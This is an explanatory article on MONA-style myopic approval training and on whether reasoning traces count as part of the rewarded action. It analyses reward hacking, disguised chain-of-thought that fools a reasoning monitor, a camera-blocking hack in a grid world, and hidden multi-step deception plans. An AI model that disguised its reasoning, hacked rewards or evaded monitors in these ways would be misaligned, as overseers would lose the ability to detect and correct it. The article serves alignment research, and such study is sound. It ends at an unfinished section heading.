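# Chain-of-thought reasoning as part of one rewarded action in myopic training

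## Training an agent by approval of one action at a time

Myopic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which an AI agent learns from one step at a time. A person or a model scores each step, and only that score, not the task's eventual outcome, makes the step more or less likely in future. One version for language models is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. In MONA the scorer, here called the approver, judges each step by how good it seems for the future. Current agents often write pages of reasoning before they act, so anyone who trains them by approval has to decide whether that reasoning is part of what earns the score.

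### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities through trial and error. The trainer gives the model a task, samples an output and scores it with a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model produces more of what the scoring favours, which may not be what the trainer intended.

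An agent works over several steps, such as running a command, reading the result and running another. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so if the tenth command completes the task, training also strengthens the nine before it. This passing of later rewards to earlier steps, or carry-back, is the main source of the method's power. It lets the agent learn early actions whose benefit appears only at the end, without anyone having to understand why they work.

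Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the high reward. For example, a shop assistant whose pay depends on customer ratings gets a good rating by telling a customer that a badly cut coat looks splendid. Chatbots do much the same when they agree with a user's mistaken belief, a habit that researchers call sycophancy.

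In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high total reward through several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough on their own. For example, an employee who writes her own targets makes them trivially easy in January, then collects a bonus in December for meeting them all. The easy targets earn her no bonus until she meets them, and the little work she did that year would not have met honest targets.

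Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This fails when nobody notices, and multi-step hacks can be much harder to notice. There are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human has met before. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

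### The MONA objective

At step *i* the agent is in a situation $s_i$ and takes an action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over what might happen next, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. The first term is reward now. Everything in the brackets is expected later reward, and it reaches the present step by carry-back. MONA removes the brackets and puts a judgement in their place, so that the agent maximizes

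$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval: the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose the boss scores easy January targets at 0.5 and demanding ones at 0.7, and the December bonus is 1.0 under easy targets and 0.6 under demanding ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with no discounting, easy targets earn 1.5 in total and demanding ones 1.3, so the employee learns to write easy targets. MONA trains the employee on the boss's January score alone, which is higher for demanding targets, so she learns to write those instead. The boss gives the same scores in both cases and doesn't have to notice that easy targets inflate the bonus. Farquhar and colleagues likewise gave both methods identical feedback in their main experiments, so that only carry-back differed.

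MONA would also have taught easy targets if the boss had preferred them in January, because the method does not prevent single-step hacking. According to a short theorem in the paper, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval when it acts, but no incentive to control any later situation or reward. It can therefore still gain by misleading the approver about the current step, but not by setting up a hack three steps later.

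Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, describe this as a choice between two sources of foresight. With "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm finds which actions lead to good results later. With "foresight-via-reward", a human predicts this and scores actions accordingly. MONA takes all its foresight from the second source. The resulting agent can work faster and at larger scale than its approver, and it can propose a plan that the approver would never have thought of, provided it can explain why the plan should work.

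### Why the approver must not look at outcomes

All of this depends on the approver scoring each action by how good it seems, without first seeing what it leads to. If the boss waited until December and looked at the bonus before scoring the January targets, the easy targets would get the high score, and the approval would reintroduce carry-back. This requirement also rules out several popular ways of automatically generating feedback for each step, because they work backwards from final results.

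Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible forms of approval by how far they depend on outcomes:

- At the safe end, the approver asks whether the action would help if the approver had to finish the task personally.
- A looser form asks how useful the action looks on the assumption that the agent will carry on. The authors expect this often to be the right choice, and their main experiments used it.
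- Further along, the approver plays out the rest of the task in a simulator and scores the action by the result.
- At the far end the approver does so in the real world and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning, at which point MONA and ordinary training are the same thing.

The protection can fail well before the far end. In one experiment, a frozen model finished each task and its result served as the approval. The multi-step hack came back because the agent learned to slip information to the frozen model.

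Within the restriction, the approver can evaluate an action as thoroughly as resources allow. It can commission a research project, consult another model or hear the agent's own explanation, although an explanation gives the agent another opportunity for single-step hacking. It is less clear whether the approver should use prediction markets, because traders may foresee that a trick will work and bid the action up, leading the approver to reward the trick without anyone having pointed it out. The restriction is also not quite total. In the discussion under the blog post, one author recommended showing the approver of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, since this seems safe and prevents many silly errors.

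### Two assumptions, and a cost

Swapping multi-step hacks for single-step ones is progress only on two assumptions, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state both.

The case for approving one action at a time rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long trajectory. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation or tamper with a sensor, and it starts from a situation the approver can still recognise. The second is that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. The designer chooses the size of a step and can keep its possible impact small. Rewards for distant outcomes encourage an agent to acquire whatever helps with almost any goal, such as money or influence, whereas a single-step hack is more likely to produce something merely useless.

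Both assumptions are plausible for small steps but become less so as steps grow, so the safety argument depends a good deal on step size. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a single step that is very long or very consequential is very hard to evaluate.

Training by approval makes an agent less capable. An agent that learns only what its approver can appreciate would have great difficulty learning AlphaGo's Move 37. It will also, almost by definition, collect less measured reward than an agent under ordinary training, which is a real loss when the measure is sound. In 2025 the authors advised against using MONA on current systems, whose risks they considered limited, and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

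### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Since Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, his decisions can be only as good as the less capable of the two allows.

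Christiano thought the scheme worthwhile anyway, partly because Hugh's rating is mostly hypothetical. Hugh can "think" about each decision for far longer than would be practical if he were making it himself. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore rather than its final move. Christiano also allowed Hugh to use hindsight, which MONA rules out.

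In the chess example, Arthur has to calculate to predict Hugh's ratings, and this calculation might be goal-directed even if his final choice is not. Christiano proposed applying approval to decisions about what to calculate as well, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. He was not sure this could work, and wrote that the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

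Later writers developed the idea under the name of process-based supervision, but disagreed about how to treat the model's thinking. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, called for breaking tasks into parts that humans understand and supervising the reasoning steps directly, with as little opaque computation as possible between them. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), researchers rewarded a model for each correct step of a mathematical argument rather than only for the final answer. They saw a safety benefit in directly training the model to write reasoning that people endorse.

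Holden Karnofsky, who got the idea mainly from Christiano, meant something looser. Steven Byrnes worked out what Karnofsky meant over a very long exchange of comments and described it in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023). On this account, the AI has no contact with the outside world while it thinks. It then proposes a step, and an auditor sometimes scores the proposal before anyone carries it out. The score trains only what the AI did since its previous proposal. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that brainstorms for five hours and then proposes to send a certain email. This still counts as process-based supervision, even though the humans see none of the brainstorming.

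Byrnes agrees that this solves the narrow problem it targets, which is that trainers may unknowingly reward small acts of power-seeking until they become large ones. But he doubts that the resulting AI would get much done. He compares it to a person who believes, whenever she is about to send an email, that the world will end when she presses Send. She expects her boss to judge her at the gates of heaven on whether the email looked like a good idea, so she doesn't care whether the recipient ever reads it.

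Such an AI, while designing an aeroplane, might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but the auditor, who has not been following the design, would have to pick it out from many others that look equally sensible.

Byrnes writes about a kind of AI rather unlike today's language models, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to them. The bolt example seems to apply well enough, since an approver of any long project has the same trouble with context. MONA's experiments with language models ran for only two steps each, too few to show whether it does.

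One of MONA's authors has confirmed that MONA is the idea Byrnes described, and traced it to Christiano. The 2025 paper supplied the formal objective and the experiments. It also distinguished scoring every step from training each step only on its own score. The term "process supervision" tends to blur the two, but a trainer can score every step and still use later scores to reward earlier steps.

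### Reasoning traces and the monitors that read them

In 2023, an agent that brainstormed for five hours before sending an email was a thought experiment. Agents now routinely do something comparable, except that they write much of it down. A reasoning trace, which developers also call a chain of thought, a scratchpad or thinking, is the text that a model writes before an action. Each token in the trace becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can work through a problem in stages before it acts. Traces can run to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

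Traces are in ordinary language, so people can read them. A reasoning monitor is a person or, far more often, a model that searches traces for signs of misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly use one language model to review another agent's actions, its reasoning or both, so that they can block an action before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

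Traces are a valuable part of that evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor, though the leading models were not perfectly monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several organisations, had already recommended investing in this kind of monitoring while warning that it might be fragile. More recent evidence supports that warning. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

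Approval training can add to the pressure on the chain of thought, because it may reward the text that the monitor reads. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that process supervision could improve safety but may require training the reasoning. It leaves open the possibility that process supervision is the right choice even if monitorability suffers.

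A coding agent might write twenty thousand words of reasoning about a failing program and then issue one command that edits a file. An approver who sees only the command has a small, legible action to judge, as MONA's two assumptions require. But the model produces the reasoning and the command as one continuous run of tokens, so unless the trainer arranges otherwise, a good score for the command makes all of those tokens more likely, including the reasoning that the approver never read. If the approver reads and scores the reasoning too, training begins to favour reasoning that approvers like to see, and the approver no longer has a small action to judge. The MONA objective has a single term for the action, $a_i$, and two trainers could both follow the objective faithfully even if one counted only the command as $a_i$ and the other also included the reasoning.

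## What counts as one step when the agent reasons before acting

Farquhar and colleagues specify in a footnote that a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could use to choose what to do next. An agent that writes twenty thousand words of reasoning and then one command takes a single step, as long as nobody scores the reasoning separately, because nothing outside the model responds while it is still writing. The reasoning trace is therefore part of the action $a_i$.

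A trainer can treat the model's whole output as one action, with the prompt as the state before it and the finished text as the state after it, even though the model's situation changes with every token it writes. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on training language models from human feedback, justifies this on the grounds that once the model has chosen a token, the change is completely predictable, because the text only grows by that token.

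If the approver scores the reasoning trace when it is complete, that reward ends a step, and the command that follows is a separate step. The same text counts as one step if the approver instead gives a combined score after the command. Tool calls also divide reasoning into steps, because the environment responds to them. When an agent runs a search or a piece of code partway through its thinking, as many can, the thinking before and after the response belongs to different steps, even if the developer shows users a single trace.

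Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a series of steps is harder to evaluate than one step of similar length because outside responses introduce branching. If they are right, an unbroken reasoning trace should be easier to judge than an equally long exchange with tools.

Other researchers use "step" differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parts of an output deserve the reward. Its levels include segments, such as "one reasoning step", and steps or turns, meaning a complete response or a tool call with its result. "Step-level reward" can therefore mean a score for one thought or for everything up to the next tool result, which are very different things to approve.

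### What the approver sees, what the score reinforces, and when the environment responds

The task determines when the environment responds, but the trainer chooses what to show the approver and, separately, which tokens the score will reinforce. The approver may therefore see only part of the step, and the reinforced tokens need not be the ones the approver saw.

In one of the MONA experiments, a step could include text that the rater did not receive. A model first wrote tests for a program, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and then wrote the program. The researchers' software extracted the first block of code that contained tests, and a second model rated the tests in that block. Any explanation around the block was part of the step but was not passed to the rater. Farquhar and colleagues keep some details of their training procedure proprietary. If they followed the usual practice of applying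 the score to the whole output, it reinforced the explanation too.

Recent methods for training agents differ on which tokens to reinforce. According to *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), existing methods generally make no distinction between reasoning tokens and action tokens within a step. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. To look at a book under a desk lamp, the agent goes to the desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp, and these three turns receive credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method then raises or lowers the credit of individual words, but these adjustments average zero over the whole response, so the average credit across the thinking and the command together equals the turn's credit.

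*TRCA* (2026) describes the opposite choice. The model writes its reasoning and its command between separate pairs of markers, and training masks out the reasoning tokens so that only the command tokens receive credit and contribute to the update. Neither method is a form of MONA, but anyone who trains by approval also has to choose whether to credit the reasoning tokens.

The length of the trace also matters. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates how much credit an action deserves from how to spread that credit over its tokens, and notes that usual practice combines the two by giving every token of every turn the same number. If the trainer then averages over all tokens, a longer response influences training more even when its credit is the same. When a 20,000-token trace comes before a 20-token command, the trace makes up 99.9% of the response's tokens, so nearly all of an update based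 on the command would fall on the reasoning.

### The update for a trace and an action

Let $s$ be the situation, $z$ the trace and $a$ the action that follows it. The probability that the model writes both is the probability of the trace multiplied by the probability of the action given the trace. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the standard training update, called the policy gradient, has one term for each part:

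$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;W_z\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid s)\;+\;W_a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that piece of text more likely. The multipliers $W_z$ and $W_a$ determine how far training moves the weights in each direction.

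Let $R_z$ be the approver's score for the trace and $R_a$ the score for the action. In MONA, $R_a$ is the immediate reward plus the approval. The possible arrangements use different multipliers.

| Arrangement | What the approver scores | Multiplier of the trace, $W_z$ | Multiplier of the action, $W_a$ | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only rating | action | $R_a$ | $R_a$ | 1 |
| Joint rating | trace and action | $R_z+R_a$ | $R_z+R_a$ | 1 |
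| Separate scores with carry-back | trace and action | $R_z+R_a$ | $R_a$ | 2 |
| Separate approved steps | trace and action | $R_z$ | $R_a$ | 2 |
| Unrewarded reasoning | action | 0 | $R_a$ | 1 |

A trainer gets action-only rating by default. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) shows the same pattern in question answering. The reward is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after its reasoning, and it multiplies both a "reasoning term" and an answer term. Nobody judges the reasoning itself, so training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before a good answer.

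For reasoning to go unrewarded, the zero in the last row must be its multiplier after any baseline is subtracted. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each score before applying it. The sample code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this, then applies the difference to every token in the output. A trace that scores 0 when the average is 0.6 then gets a multiplier of −0.6, so training makes it less likely. Masking the reasoning keeps its multiplier at exactly zero.

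The approver scores both the trace and the action whether the method is separate approved steps or separate scores with carry-back. Only with carry-back does the action's score also count toward the trace. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) derives the carry-back update for a chain of reasoning steps that each have a reward. Each step's term is multiplied by the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, said in an interview that people who speak of process supervision for reasoning models now typically mean separate scores with carry-back (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). So a developer who reports using process supervision has probably not used separate approved steps.

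Carry-back and joint rating are also closer than the table suggests. They push the model in the same direction on average, although joint rating makes the updates noisier. Joint rating includes the trace's score, $R_z$, in the action's multiplier. But the model has already written the trace when it chooses the action, so $R_z$ is the same for every action it might choose. The extra term therefore favours none of them and averages out to zero. This holds only if the approver scores the trace without regard to the action. No sum of separate scores can reproduce a single mark for how well the two fit together.

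The reasoning and the answer can have separate multipliers without being separately approved steps. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a trace reward for the reasoning and separate signals for the answer tokens. However, the trace reward measures how well the reasoning helps the model predict a reference answer, so it still depends on success on the answer. For the trace to be a MONA step, the approver has to set $R_z$ by judging how useful the reasoning looks, before anyone sees what the model does with it.

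### An example with three thoughts

Suppose that a model facing some task can have one of three thoughts before it acts.

- In thought U, it works out what would be useful to the person it is helping.
- In thought F, it openly works out what will please the approver.
- Thought D leads to the same action as F, but the text reads like U.

Suppose an approver who reads the traces gives U and D 0.8 each, because they look alike, and gives F 0.2. The action that follows U earns an average approval of 0.7, while the action that follows F or D earns 0.9 because the model chose it to please. These invented numbers are enough to show which thoughts each arrangement makes more likely.

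| Arrangement | U | F | D | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only rating | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | F and D equally |
| Joint rating | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | D |
| Separate scores with carry-back | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | D |
| Separate approved steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | U and D equally |
| Unrewarded reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | none of them |

Under action-only rating, training moves the model away from U because the model learns to exploit an approver that is slightly too easy to please. This is single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not claim to prevent. But F is rated as highly as D, so the model gains nothing by disguising its reasoning. If it started out writing F, it can keep doing so, and a reasoning monitor can keep catching it.

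Rating the reasoning and action together rewards the disguise, because D gets both U's good mark for reasoning and F's high approval for its action. The early stages of training could easily mislead a developer. If the model starts out with each thought a third of the time, the average multiplier is about 1.43. U and D are both above this and become more common, while F becomes rarer. The developer sees openly manipulative thoughts disappearing and useful-sounding ones taking their place. Once F is nearly gone, the average lies between 1.5 and 1.7, so U is now below average and D gradually replaces it.

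Giving the trace's score more weight does not help. If the trainer multiplies it by some number $w$, the totals are $0.8w+0.7$ for U, $0.2w+0.9$ for F and $0.8w+0.9$ for D. U overtakes F once $w$ is greater than one third, but D stays 0.2 ahead of U whatever the weight. An approver who can tell D from U would help. At equal weights, D loses its lead if its trace scores below 0.6, so the example depends on a good disguise, and a rater who notices even some of the signs could reverse the result. The danger appears to be real, since OpenAI found that models under strong direct supervision of their reasoning can learn to hide their intent while they continue to misbehave.

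Approving each step separately removes D's advantage over U but does not give U an advantage. Training suppresses F and leaves U and D tied, so the result depends largely on which of them the model was more likely to write before training. Filan raised a similar worry in the interview about MONA's test-writing experiment, asking what stops a myopic agent from writing trivial tests if they score as well for correctness as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the model would not initially be inclined to write them. He also thought that the rater probably had some preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Both answers could apply to reasoning. Training does not encourage a model that rarely writes disguised thoughts to write more of them, and an approver who finds them even slightly odd will score U higher than D. But if the model already writes D more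 often than U, training on tied scores will not correct this.

If the reasoning is not rewarded, the score applies only to the action's term in the training objective, so the model learns which action to take after each thought but not which thought to have.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation's most important simplification is that it treats the model as if it had one set of weights for choosing thoughts and another for choosing actions. A language model uses the same weights for both. When training makes a pleasing action more likely, it also changes the weights that will produce the next trace, and the model may begin to write more thoughts like F or D even though no score multiplied the trace's term. Masking removes the score's direct effect on the reasoning but not this indirect one. If the trace and the action are approved as separate steps, the action's score doesn't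 multiply the trace's term, but it still changes the weights that write the trace.

The example also holds the approvals of the actions fixed. In real training, every arrangement pushes the model towards actions that please the approver, including after thought U. If the model keeps writing U but learns to follow it with the pleasing action, the approval of the action after U might rise from 0.7 to 0.9. U and D would then tie at 1.7 under joint rating. The disguise would lose its advantage, but only because U no longer explained the action. A monitor would read sincere reasoning about what is useful, followed by an action that pleases the approver. This can happen without any deceptive thought, and none of the five arrangements rules it out.

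Real traces also mix U and F. A long trace may contain a page of U, a sentence of F and then another page of U, but the approver has to give it a single score. Scoring each thought separately would avoid this, but would take the approver more time as traces get longer.

### Longer horizons and larger steps

MONA lies at one end of a range. Farquhar and colleagues also describe *M*-step myopia, in which the agent learns from the rewards of a fixed number of steps, *M*, and from nothing after that. At step *i* it maximizes

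$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)\;+\;r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

With $M=1$ this is the MONA objective. With $M$ as long as the whole task, the agent learns from every immediate reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. (The sum printed in the paper runs one step further, but the version here matches the paper's stated horizon of 1 for MONA.) Lowering the discount $\gamma$ also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas $M$-step myopia counts rewards within the horizon in full and ignores later ones.

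One experiment tested this in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole earns one point, so the agent can earn two by first blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing two boxes in. With a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew towards the full 50 steps, the agent at some point switched to blocking the camera. According to Lindner, the switch depends on how many steps lie between setting up the trick and collecting the reward.

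When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task competently, but it was still both competent and honest over a range of horizons. In the interview, Lindner put this range at something like 5 to 15 steps.

If a trainer counts the reasoning trace as one step and the action as the next, and nobody scores the trace, then the trace's reward is zero. With a horizon of two steps, the trace's multiplier is zero plus $R_a$, which is action-only rating. The training is therefore the same whether the trainer counts the trace and action as one step with a horizon of one or as two steps with a horizon of two.

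The same is true if the output is divided into smaller steps. If each of its 20,000 tokens is a step, the only reward comes at the end, and the horizon covers every token without discounting, then each token gets the final score as its multiplier, exactly as if the output were a single action. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) makes this point about a discount of 1 and shows that the equivalence fails with a lower one. When the task was to write text with a given sentiment, a discount of 0.95 per token produced more natural language than a discount of 1, with about the same sentiment scores. At 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end receives less than 1% of the final score, so nearly all of the reasoning in a long trace would go unrewarded.

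Calling a training method myopic is therefore not very informative unless one knows how large a step is. Within an unscored trace, action-only rating is ordinary reinforcement learning, because an early thought gets credit for a high score that arrives thousands of tokens later. Lindner said in the interview that strange writing in a chain of thought could in principle be a form of multi-step reward hacking, because it might help the model earn a reward that often comes only at the end. By the footnote's definition it would be single-step hacking, since no reward or outside response divides the trace. The mechanism is the same under either name, but the classification determines whether MONA is meant to prevent it. Under action-only rating, MONA is not meant to prevent it.

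An agent with a shorter horizon can sometimes earn more reward than one with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. In the interview, Lindner recalled the rewards as roughly 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one. An agent that looks one step ahead prefers the upper path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up with −91. When the horizon is longer than one step, the agent's present choice also depends on how it will act later within the horizon, and those later actions change as training goes on. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting dynamics hard to predict, though probably more benign than straightforward optimization.

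The authors offer two tests for how large a step should be. In the paper, they write that designers should shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. In the interview, Lindner recommended the largest step within which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For ordinary actions, the two tests often lead to similar step sizes. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the authors suggested that a computer-using agent should take perhaps a hundred clicks per step rather than one.

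The test of harm and the test of accurate evaluation give different answers for reasoning. Text that reaches no tool and no person does nothing to the world, so by the test of harm a trace can be as long as the developer likes, provided that the action after it is small. By the test of accurate evaluation, a trace of twenty thousand words is far too long for one approver to judge. Which test applies depends on whether the approver has to score the trace. This counts in favour of arrangements that score only the action, because they limit how much the approver must evaluate in each step.

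### Control incentives with the trace in the diagram

Theorem 3.1 is the short theorem by which a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It rests on earlier work by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and for the utilities it tries to maximize. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on some variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

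$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]$$

The right side is the utility $\mathcal{U}$ that the agent expects, given what it observes ($\mathbf{pa}^D$). The left side is the utility it would expect if a different decision $d$ affected only $X$. If the two differ, controlling $X$ is a means to higher utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to a utility through $X$.

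Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. The designers can remove this path by instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of what the user originally liked. Farquhar and colleagues regard this redesign as a special case of MONA.

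The proof of Theorem 3.1 is short. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from the action $a_i$ through the present situation and every later one to every later reward. All the rewards are utilities, so the agent has a control incentive on all the situations and rewards from step *i* onwards. Under MONA, the only utilities for the decision at step *i* are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. The arrows from the action lead through the situation $s_i$ to these two and end there. Later rewards are not utilities for this decision and do not lead to one, so the agent has no control incentive on them.

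We now add the trace as a node $z$, with an arrow to the action $a$. Everitt and colleagues' results cover one decision at a time, so we treat writing the trace as the decision and hold fixed how the model will act afterwards. We assume for now that whoever scores the action does not see the trace.

- Under action-only rating, the path runs from $z$ through $a$ to $R_a$. The model has an incentive to use its reasoning to steer the action towards high approval, and none to make the reasoning look good.
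- Joint rating and separate scores with carry-back add an arrow from $z$ to $R_z$, which is now also a utility. The model has an incentive to influence the action and an incentive to influence how the approver judges the reasoning. Thought D serves both.
- Under separate approved steps, $R_z$ is the only utility for the trace. This is Theorem 3.1 with the trace as step *i* and the action as step *i* + 1. The model has no incentive to plan for the action's approval, and equally none to think anything useful beyond what the trace's approver can recognise as useful.
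- Under unrewarded reasoning, the trace has no utility at all, so there is nothing for it to be a means to.

Letting the approver of the action read the trace adds an arrow from $z$ directly to $R_a$. Under action-only rating, this creates an incentive to write reasoning that persuades the approver, even though nobody scores the reasoning. A trainer who wants to avoid pressure on how the trace looks therefore has to hide it from whoever scores the action or mask it from the update.

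The choice of arrangement affects only what happens between two responses from the environment. The theorem still holds from one action to the next, as long as no score from a later action is passed back to an earlier one.

However, a path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers, and Everitt and colleagues note that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram for joint rating is the same whether D leads U by 0.2 or trails it because the approver sees through the disguise. A missing path is stronger evidence, since it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. But even that result applies only to the objective and the policies that are optimal for it, while a real model shares weights between trace and action and has habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that a MONA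 agent will avoid multi-step hacks, because it could set one up by chance if the set-up earns high approval for other reasons. Similarly, a model that already writes plans to deceive its approver can keep writing them even when the training arrangement gives it no incentive to.

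## Whether hidden reasoning can plan deception the approver never rates

Under action-only rating, approval of a short command also strengthens the long trace before it. That trace could contain a plan to deceive the approver over several steps, and training might then strengthen the plan although nobody had judged it. This worry depends on five premises:

1. Approval of an action also reinforces the trace that led to it.
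2. A long trace has room to predict the approver's reaction, compare candidate actions and plan later steps.
3. The approver does not read the trace.
4. Some actions look good to the approver and also serve a different plan.
5. The agent has a motive to pursue such a plan.

If all five premises hold, an agent that learns from one approved action at a time could still carry out a multi-step scheme. Most of the disagreement is about the motive, because the other four hold in many plausible training set-ups.

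### What approval does to reasoning nobody reads

Approving an action directly reinforces the reasoning trace under action-only rating, joint rating, and separate scores with carry-back. Under separate approved steps or unrewarded reasoning, approving the action affects the trace only because the same weights produce both.

Where approval does reach the trace, deceptive reasoning becomes more common only if it earns more than the honest reasoning it competes with. Take a simplified training rule in which each update multiplies the probability of every trace by $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the score of the action that follows, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After $n$ updates, the probabilities of a deceptive trace, $p_D$, and an honest one, $p_H$, stand in the ratio

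$$\frac{p_D^{(n)}}{p_H^{(n)}}=\frac{p_D^{(0)}}{p_H^{(0)}}\;e^{\,n(R_D-R_H)}$$

If both traces lead to the same action, their scores are equal and the ratio never changes. If the deceptive trace earns 0.01 more, it can start a thousand times rarer and still catch up after about 690 updates. If it earns 0.01 less, it becomes another thousand times rarer over the same period. Real training is noisier, and a trace can drift in either direction by chance. But a plan does not become more common just because the approver doesn't read it; it has to produce actions that the approver likes better.

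Current models have room to plan. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to the Claude models that accept a fixed thinking budget, sets a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens, suggests 16,000 or more for complex tasks and recommends special handling only above 32,000. If evaluating one sequence of actions takes 200 tokens, an agent with five options at each of three steps would need 25,000 tokens to evaluate all 125 sequences, while a 100-token trace would end halfway through the first.

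An honest agent also has reason to use hidden reasoning to plan ahead and predict what the approver will think, because MONA's approver rewards actions that seem good for the future. Planning doesn't strictly require a long trace, however. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model can act as if it had planned without planning explicitly, by imitating patterns that planning beings created. A model that predicts one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph in the same way.

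The trainer may hide the trace from the approver so that the model has no reason to make its reasoning persuasive. In other cases the trace is unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its Claude models, developers never see the raw chain of thought. They get at most a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they don't get even that unless they ask for it. A company that builds a purchasing agent on such a model and asks its staff to approve each purchase could not show them the full trace.

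Still, a plan that nobody rates may be detected, because whoever trains the model can run a reasoning monitor over traces that the approver never reads. How much the monitor would detect is a separate question.

### A supplier chosen in three approved steps

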